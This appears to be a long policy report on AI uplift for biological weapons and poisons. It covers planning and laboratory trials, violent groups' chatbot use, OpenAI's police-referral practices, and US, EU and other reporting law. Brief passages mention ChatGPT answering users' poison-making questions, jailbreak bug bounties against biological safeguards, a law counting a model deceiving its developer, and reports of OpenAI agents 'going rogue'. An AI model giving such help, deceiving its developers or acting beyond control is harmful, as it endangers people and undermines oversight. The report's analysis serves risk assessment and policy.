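Other researchers have asked people to write plans for an attack. OpenAI published an early study of this kind in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders marked their answers out of 10.

The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Their answers were also slightly more complete. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could easily have arisen by chance. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also found no significant difference that year when it compared attack plans made with and without chatbots.

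Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's 2025 trials, AI did notably help participants plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Those trials had only about eight to ten participants. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with PhD-level biologists. Those with AI help earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

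Chatbots are becoming more helpful for this kind of work, and both beginners and trained people appear to benefit. But a grader can judge only whether a written plan looks right, and can easily miss small practical errors that would ruin the work.

### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that use skills similar to those needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google along with the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used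 a chatbot.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The companies' classifiers were off during the trial, so they cannot explain the result.

Other measures were more favourable to the chatbots. On one basic task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The chatbot group also finished that task about six days sooner on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked across the trial.

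Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62. They calculated this estimate after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core work. Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems fair.

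In some ways the beginners had an easier time than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set anything up or combine the separate steps into one project. Half were from biological fields. In other ways they had a harder time, since they could work only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help.

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, had ten participants and found no significant benefit.

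### Why expert-level chatbots did not produce expert beginners

The chatbots in the trial came from the same generation that had outscored virologists on written tests. Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between those scores and the trial's results. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Beginners may also use chatbots badly. In the trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph can help a chatbot identify what has gone wrong. But people who used the chatbots more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at the basic task.

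Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Between weeks two and eight, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

All this seemed to support the virologists who stress hands-on skill. But after a closer look at the participants' chats and notebooks, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, that bad advice from the chatbots was a large part of the problem.

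They examined one task that began with choices a participant could make entirely at a computer. Sixty people in the chatbot group got that far, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But the notebooks showed that many went on to use the wrong materials, and by the last attempt only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Only 12 finished the task, so the original count had made it look as though most had failed at the lab work.

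Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The higher rate may overstate beginners' manual skill, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Some of those with a bad plan would probably have failed even with a good one. Still, about half of the 60 people had a bad plan, so their failures are not evidence that they lacked manual skill.

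How much a more accurate chatbot could help depends on the reason for the failures. It would do little for someone who lacks the manual skill, but it could do a lot for someone who was following the wrong plan.

### Why the trial does not settle the matter for today's models

The laboratory trial is good evidence about the period when people reportedly began asking ChatGPT these questions. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and gave participants the OpenAI models of that summer, though they had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. It is weaker evidence about someone who asked in early 2026, and weaker still about someone asking now.

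Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The team expects future trials to find more uplift. Chan and colleagues cite research that concluded that current leading models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Both findings concern the quality of the advice, and a new trial would have to test whether a beginner could carry it out. LabBench gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot could rescue every experiment that goes wrong.

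Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They note that specialised biology tools have appeared since the trial, and they expect people to get better at using chatbots.

Another trial would be slow and expensive. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and companies released four leading models while it was under way. In METR's article, one of the people who worked on the trial recommends repeating such studies about every six months and points out that this one tested only beginners. A trained biologist might gain more from a chatbot, as the planning studies suggest, but an experiment with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

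Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked specialists, and people with a strong record of predicting events, about the Active Site trial. They overestimated how many participants would succeed, with or without a chatbot. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that chatbots made beginners five times as successful. This estimate is informed opinion from forecasters who had been wrong about the first trial, but it implies that the danger would grow much less than beginners' success in the laboratory.

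### Poisons are a different problem

None of these studies set out to measure help with poisons, and the virus research is a poor guide here.

Poisoning someone generally takes less skill than making a virus, so a lack of laboratory experience is less likely to stop a plotter. Poisoning can still be difficult. Alexe places ricin between improvised chemicals and complex biological weapons, and notes that plotters have usually produced crude, impure material. If a chatbot corrected a plotter's mistakes, a victim who would otherwise have survived could die.

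The argument that the information is already in books is stronger for poisons, because much of it is old, simple and widely published. A chatbot therefore probably adds less to what a determined person could find elsewhere, but it could still make a difference to someone less determined. Alexe reports that analysts who looked at chatbot transcripts worried about how the systems help people combine scattered facts into a coherent plan, check whether it is feasible and become more confident. The analysts were thinking of users with some relevant background, but many poisons don't require much.

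The likely harm from a single answer is therefore much smaller than from one about a contagious virus, but more people could act on it. The most direct evidence about the exchanges in the Journal's article is still the experts' second-hand verdict on how accurate the answers were.

### Have violent groups used chatbots?

Alexe cites an analysis by Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, that found terrorist and violent extremist groups were using AI mainly to produce and translate propaganda. The analysis covered more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. However, a collection of published material would contain a lot of propaganda and would miss anything a plotter asked a chatbot in private.

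The New York Times reported in July 2026 that members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles so that they could jump, and had then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl may be right that a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped them just as much, but they reportedly used the chatbot.

The documented case closest to the Journal's subject is the alleged ricin plot for which police in Gujarat arrested a doctor. Alexe, citing an assessment by Indago Technologies, writes that the doctor was allegedly working with two younger accomplices under a handler from Islamic State's Khorasan branch, and that the group planned to poison large numbers of people in several cities. The doctor had used ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot to research materials and possible suppliers.

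It is hard to tell what the chatbot contributed. The doctor had medical training, a handler and a search engine, and might have found the same information without AI. Investigators concluded that he had not yet produced ricin when they arrested him.

Neither Alexe nor Pearl describes a completed biological or poison attack that investigators have traced to a chatbot's help. A chatbot may still have helped with one, because a poisoning can pass for a natural death, and even when the police recognise it, they may not find the killer's chats or make them public.

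## How did OpenAI and other developers respond?

OpenAI defended its safeguards in general terms and, in the published accounts of the Journal's article, did not deny any of the main findings. Pearl reports that the company told the Journal it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them for safety before release. It also said it refers users to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real. OpenAI has since published a figure for its referrals and backed several bills on biological risk, but there is no public evidence that the article prompted either step.

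### What OpenAI answered and what it left open

OpenAI's first two statements are consistent with everything the Journal reported, because a model may still give some users a guide to making a poison even if the company designed it to refuse and tested it carefully.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, so it evidently accepts that people asked them. Its remark about credible dangers seems meant to explain why it didn't tell the authorities. It refers cases that meet its standard, and these presumably did not. The accounts don't include any explanation of how OpenAI applied that standard to the user who spoke of killing their parents.

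OpenAI appears to have said less about the answers themselves. In April, it said the New York Times' transcripts weren't detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Pearl, The Decoder and CybersecAsia don't report OpenAI offering a similar defence of the exchanges in the Journal's article, or responding to the claims that it lowered GPT-5's risk rating and that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often.

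OpenAI may have said more than these short summaries include. Pearl thought the statement about identifying and disrupting attempts to get harmful information was the Journal's paraphrase of an OpenAI spokesperson.

### Replies from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

The same three accounts contain no reply from Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta. The findings about real users concerned ChatGPT, so the Journal may not have asked the other companies for comment, or they may have seen no need to respond.

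Anthropic had commented on the subject a few months before the Journal's report, after the Times published its transcripts. A spokesperson told Inc. that the company recognised the risk and was working on protections that would still let AI support biomedical research. OpenAI and xAI did not respond to Inc.'s questions.

### When OpenAI goes to the police

OpenAI changed its criteria for referring users to the police while people were asking chatbots about biological weapons and poisons. It described its practice in 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*. When it detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the team could report a user to the police if a reviewer decided that the user posed an imminent threat to others.

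Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes OpenAI's standard for reporting an account as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI applied this standard in June 2025 to an account that it banned but did not report. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Global News reports that the company had not found "credible or imminent planning" in the account.

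After the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it had made its criteria for referring accounts more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. According to Global News, OpenAI wrote that it had made the change "several months" earlier, which suggests late 2025.

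If that is right, OpenAI judged the conversations from summer 2025 under the older, stricter criteria. The ricin conversation, which one South Korean newspaper dates to early 2026, probably came after the change. That makes the lack of a referral harder to explain, because the user had reportedly named a means and the intended victims. OpenAI may have decided that the threat was not serious, or nobody may have reviewed the conversation in time.

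The new criteria are more flexible about evidence, but the danger must still be imminent and credible. OpenAI kept both words in the policy it published in April 2026. They suit a threat to shoot people tomorrow better than an attempt to make a virus, which by OpenAI's estimate would take weeks or months of questions. Someone starting such a project might be a credible danger long before the danger was imminent.

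Many people who ask about poisons would also be hard to judge under either version, because their questions reveal a possible means but often no target or date.

### Who decides, and what the police receive

Under the April policy, the reviewers who read flagged conversations can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass it on. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and may consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI does not say who makes the final decision to call the police.

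Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI doesn't say in the policy whether it tells users that it has referred them. Telling them could warn someone who may be planning violence.

A clear threshold does little if nobody reads the conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. The article's summary is undated, so the team may have grown since. But if it was that understaffed in 2025 or early 2026, some users may have gone unreported because reviewers read their messages late.

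OpenAI has published more about how it handles government requests for user data than about what it sends to authorities on its own initiative. Under a policy that took effect on 1 January 2026, it gives governments the data they request only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

One recent case gives a rough idea of what a referral can contain. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators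 only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

If the lawyer is right, such a referral would leave out the chatbot's replies. In a case about poison, investigators would need those replies to know whether the person had received usable instructions.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

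Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the more flexible criteria led to more referrals. OpenAI also didn't publish a breakdown by country, the number of arrests that followed, or the number of cases that involved a threat to a particular person. The number of referrals about poisons or biological weapons, if there were any, is also unknown.

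OpenAI cited the Brazilian case as an example of referrals making a difference. But the dates of the man's custody indicate that he was arrested in June, before the quarter began, so his case was probably not one of the 200.

In June, OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used its AI each week, so its current 200 referrals a quarter amount to about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. A company that makes that many referrals would not have been overwhelmed by the cases the Journal found, which involved a few hundred people asking about weapons and poisons over roughly a year. The volume of cases alone is therefore a poor explanation for why OpenAI reported none of them, although it may have had fewer reviewers then.

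OpenAI is more precise about requests from governments. The table combines its report for the second half of 2025 with the newer figures in its *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| For content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

The number of requests of each kind nearly doubled or more. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests, and only one of ten emergency requests. These numbers do not include users whom OpenAI reported on its own initiative. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would make more than 400 such referrals in half a year, many times the number of emergency requests it receives.

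According to the same page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. OpenAI can evidently count and publish its reports to outside bodies, but the page has no equivalent figure for referrals about violence.

That may change in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports. It will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has committed to sharing "meaningful findings", though Rijo notes that the company will decide which findings are meaningful. It has not promised to publish referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats it ended.

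### How other companies' policies compare

Much less is known about how other developers handle such users. Like OpenAI, Anthropic publishes periodic reports on government requests for data. Anthropic says it challenges requests that are too broad or legally deficient. It also notifies the affected users unless it believes that the law forbids this or that the situation is extraordinary, such as an imminent risk of serious harm.

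Those rules apply when the authorities approach Anthropic. They do not cover when Anthropic would report someone who had asked Claude for help with a weapon, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's referral threshold.

The accounts of the Journal's article don't cover when or how often Google, xAI or Meta report users. Digi.no notes only that companies in general don't necessarily report the users they ban. Without each company's thresholds and numbers, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI was unusually reluctant to report its users or was following industry practice.

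### What developers had already done before the article

A letter urging Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders was public by 5 June, seven weeks before the Journal's article. CybersecAsia nevertheless cites it in reporting that AI leaders began calling for regulation "in response".

The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two think tanks organised the appeal. Dozens of scientists and security specialists also signed, as did some manufacturers of synthetic DNA, including Twist Bioscience, even though the manufacturers would have to follow the new rules. The signatories also asked Congress to make suppliers keep records of their sales, which could help investigators trace an attack.

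OpenAI published its biodefence plan the same month. Besides trusted access, the plan covers faster development of treatments, earlier detection of outbreaks, better diagnostics and ways to measure whether these efforts work. OpenAI expects other developers' models to gain similar biological abilities, so it wants to get the strongest defensive tools to public health agencies and other trusted groups first. Those tools could still be useful if someone gets dangerous help from a model OpenAI doesn't control.

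OpenAI's bio bug bounty programmes are older still, having run since 2025. They pay approved outsiders who find a jailbreak that defeats the company's biological safeguards. They are good for finding clever attacks, but less likely to reveal the problem in the Journal's article, where most people seem to have asked directly and some got an answer.

### OpenAI's September call for binding rules

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for incident reports. The requirements would apply only to the few companies developing the most capable models.

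Lehane does not mention the Journal's article. His main concern was that AI could speed up its own development. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the announcement to OpenAI's own agents going rogue.

OpenAI discussed biology mainly in its support for AB 1864, a California bill on screening orders for synthetic genes. Lehane called screening a physical safeguard against biological threats that AI makes easier. Screening could stop someone who had good instructions from a chatbot but still needed made-to-order DNA. It would do little about most of the questions in the Journal's article, because poisoning someone doesn't usually require synthetic genes.

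OpenAI wanted companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into, and it supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents". It was still working out which incidents should count, and the rules might have covered ChatGPT's failures, depending on that definition. Lehane proposed nothing about referrals, so under his plan OpenAI would remain free to decide which users to report.

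The Next Web objected in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller competitor would need a new department to comply. Lehane's plan to exempt start-ups and small developers would answer much of that objection if Congress wrote the exemption into law.

The Next Web also noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, uses his own money to fund a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. OpenAI itself was supporting state bills in California at the time. Lehane acknowledged that the company had at first declined to endorse some of those bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's abilities.

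Six days later, OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills in Congress: the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. NDTV's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026) credits Politico with reporting this first. OpenAI believes the bills will help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat from biological weapons and synthetic viruses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026).

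OpenAI also backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to have independent evaluators assess their models' safety, though OpenAI has no obligation under the provision unless it becomes law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top executive endorsed the idea.

### New limits on what ChatGPT discusses

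OpenAI announced more immediate changes on 30 October, along with its referral figure. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even when a question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking.

These rules depend less on guessing what someone intends, which is the hardest part of judging a question about poison. They will also block some people with good reasons to ask. The limit on weapons information applies only to accounts OpenAI believes belong to teenagers, and the company estimates age partly from behaviour. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can verify their age through an outside company.

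ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Ending the chat could cut short a conversation like the one about ricin, but only if the system detects the threat before ChatGPT gives the instructions.

Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. An alert can bring in someone who knows the user without involving the police. But if a teenager with a linked account had a conversation like the one about ricin, the alert would go to the people the teenager had talked of killing.

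## Did any law require OpenAI to tell the authorities?

No US federal law required OpenAI to report the users it banned, according to The Decoder and CybersecAsia. CybersecAsia adds that no federal law requires AI companies to restrict questions about biological weapons and poisons either. A bill on incident reports was before Congress in July 2026 but had not passed.

The statutes support the outlets' reading. Federal law makes it a crime to build a biological weapon and lets a company warn the police in an emergency, but neither provision requires a company to report a user. California and the European Union require AI developers to report incidents, but mostly after people have been harmed, and the accounts of the Journal's article describe no victim. A European law on online services comes closest to requiring a report, but it could have applied only if some of the users were in the EU.

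### The crime of making a biological weapon

The main federal law on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. Under section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Attempts, threats and conspiracies carry the same penalty. Possessing an agent or toxin of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies is a separate crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

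The section covers toxins, so someone who made ricin to kill their parents would probably violate it. Merely asking a chatbot how to make ricin probably would not be a violation, although prosecutors might use the conversation as evidence if the person later tried to make it. The section does not cover purely chemical poisons.

The law could in theory also apply to a company, since it punishes anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or "any organization" to obtain such a weapon. But a lone user is not an organisation, and it would be hard to show that a company had knowingly helped when it had trained its chatbot to refuse. A company would be in a much worse position if it kept serving a terrorist group after its reviewers had understood the group's plans, but OpenAI closed the accounts.

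Section 175 contains no duty to report. A company that learns of a stranger's plan does not break it merely by staying silent.

### Permission to warn the police

Privacy law could even have hindered a referral. Under the Stored Communications Act's general rule, in the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (2023), a company that offers electronic communication or remote computing services to the public must not knowingly reveal the contents of its customers' messages.

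The Act has an exception that lets a company disclose messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The wording is the same in the U.S. Code (2010) and in the newer text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. OpenAI's policy on government requests for data uses almost the same test.

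The exception only permits disclosure, as the word "voluntary" in the section's title suggests. If OpenAI's reviewers had believed the user who spoke of killing their parents and thought the danger urgent, the Act would have let them send the conversation to the police, but would not have penalised them for deciding against it.

A months-long effort to make a virus is a poor fit for both this exception and OpenAI's own standard of imminent danger. Another exception lets a company give the police messages that appear to concern a crime, but only if it came across them inadvertently. OpenAI scans conversations on purpose, so it would struggle to rely on that exception.

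The newer text also lets companies comply with orders for data from certain foreign governments, but that provision doesn't help a company that wants to volunteer a warning about a user abroad.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers ChatGPT. Congress wrote it in 1986 for services that carry or store people's messages, and a chatbot also generates one side of the conversation. If the Act does not cover chatbots, OpenAI needed no exception from it, though other privacy laws and the company's own promises to users could still have limited what it shared. Under either reading, the Act did not require OpenAI to tell the authorities.

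### The crime that online services must report

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual exploitation to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. This duty presumably explains most of OpenAI's many reports to the centre. The company had no comparable federal duty to report questions about poisons.

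The duty begins only when a company has actual knowledge of the facts, so a company does not break it by failing to report material it never noticed. If Congress had written a similar rule for weapons, it would have applied only to conversations that OpenAI's staff had reviewed.

Even this law does not require companies to report signs that someone is planning a crime. PolicyRisk's plain-language summary, *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, explains that companies must report a likely crime but only "may" report a planned one. Most of the conversations in the Journal's article showed, at most, signs of planning. If Congress had copied the law word for word, replacing child exploitation with biological weapons, OpenAI might still have been free not to report someone who only asked how to make ricin.

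### California's SB 53

California was the only American state with a law in force that came close to covering these cases. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to apply to the conversations from summer 2025. It could have applied to the ricin conversation if that took place in early 2026, as 김 reports.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI laws, shows that the duty to file incident reports falls on "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies. But the model involved in the incident must also exceed that threshold, and a smaller one such as GPT-5 mini might not. The law encourages reports about models below the threshold but doesn't require them.

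A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly. It covers:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely
- harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" becomes real.

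Only the last of these could apply to a chatbot that helps a poisoner. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do that is by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon.

The list does not cover users' questions, however alarming, and it covers a dangerous answer only if harm follows. If the user who spoke of killing their parents had done so, two deaths would have been far below the threshold.

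OpenAI would have had another defence, because the definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Much of the information about poisons fits that description. A prosecutor could reply that a guide fitted to one person's problem is not substantially similar to facts scattered across several books. Whether chatbots are more dangerous than books would then become a legal question, which the text of SB 53 does not settle.

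When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. It would not require OpenAI to report an ordinary murder threat, though it might apply if a group had released a pathogen with a model's help and was about to release more.

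The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report. A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to reviewing its safeguards when it finds good evidence that they are not working, so ignoring the dangerous answers after SB 53 took effect might have been a violation. No public evidence shows that OpenAI ignored them, and the commitment to review safeguards does not require the company to tell the state when one fails.

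### Who else could have told California?

Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal that California's emergency office, Cal OES, describes on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An expert who had reviewed the ChatGPT exchanges could have used it. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks. A developer may not punish them for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover disclosures to newspapers, so it would not have applied to any OpenAI employees who spoke to the Journal, though other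 laws might have.

Outsiders might not know if OpenAI had filed an incident report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The emergency office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised, combined information. The outlets' accounts suggest that OpenAI filed nothing about these users, and SB 53 gave it no clear reason to.

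### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, did not apply in July 2026 because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's computing threshold and California's definition of a critical safety incident. Like California's law, it would not have covered a question or an answer that led to no harm, even if it had been in force.

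New York gives developers much less time. They must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's, but a developer that has already told the police must still tell the office, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A large developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

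The new office may also be able to ask developers for more information. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that New York gave its regulator broad power to make rules and California did not. New York's law specifically allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements. The office might therefore try to collect information about near misses, such as a chatbot giving someone an accurate guide that they never used. Its power to do so is untested, and DWT warns that the federal government could challenge both states' laws.

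### The EU AI Act

The European Union requires reports about much smaller harms. Its AI Act applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

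The duty was new when the reported conversations began. It has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. But the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, eight days after the Journal published its article.

The Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other kinds of damage. One victim is enough, whereas California's law requires more than 50. If someone in France had followed ChatGPT's instructions and killed a parent, OpenAI would probably have had to report the death once it knew of the connection.

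But something harmful still has to happen. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 115* likewise refers to cases where developing or using a model "causes a serious incident". An unused guide to making ricin would not seem to qualify.

The definition leaves some room for argument. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The Act also counts breaches of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights, and a lawyer might argue that a dangerous answer is such a breach. I think that argument would be weak. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) aims to align the Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible, and the OECD separates events that caused harm from those that only could have. The guidance covers a different category, high-risk AI systems, so it supports my view only indirectly.

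### What the EU's code of practice adds

The Act doesn't define "without undue delay", but a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, fills in the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter, and OpenAI has signed the code. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to file a first report, depending on how serious the incident is, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For those incidents, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

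A report must cover what happened, who was affected, how the model was involved and why it went wrong. The code does not set up these reports as a way to refer dangerous users to the police.

Signatories must also look for serious incidents beyond what their own systems flag, in places such as news coverage and research papers. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission wants companies to keep track of relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because the evidence is easily lost. OpenAI may therefore have had reason to keep records of the dangerous answers even though it did not have to send them to anyone.

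### Laws that might require a referral abroad

The outlets that said OpenAI had no duty to report the users were referring to American law. The users were spread around the world, and other countries' laws could require a report.

The most relevant law is probably the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and similar services. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the police or courts promptly if it learns of something that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. A conversation in which someone asks how to make ricin and talks of killing their parents could well meet that test.

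Article 18 would have applied only if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users at their request. A social network clearly fits that definition, but it is debatable whether a chatbot does when it stores private conversations. The connection to the EU also matters, and the published accounts do not give the users' countries. Without those facts, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI had a duty under this law or broke it.

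Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that a person knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. Parliament did not write the rule with chatbot companies in mind, and it is unclear whether it could apply to OpenAI. It would not cover most plans to poison a relative, because they are not terrorism.

The most public dispute over a chatbot company not telling the authorities has been in Canada, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister concerned the company's own criteria for referrals, so it does not establish what Canadian law required. A case about a planned shooting also would not necessarily settle how the law treats questions about poison.

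### The laws compared

The table covers the American and EU laws discussed above. "These cases" means the conversations in the Journal's article, as the other outlets describe them.

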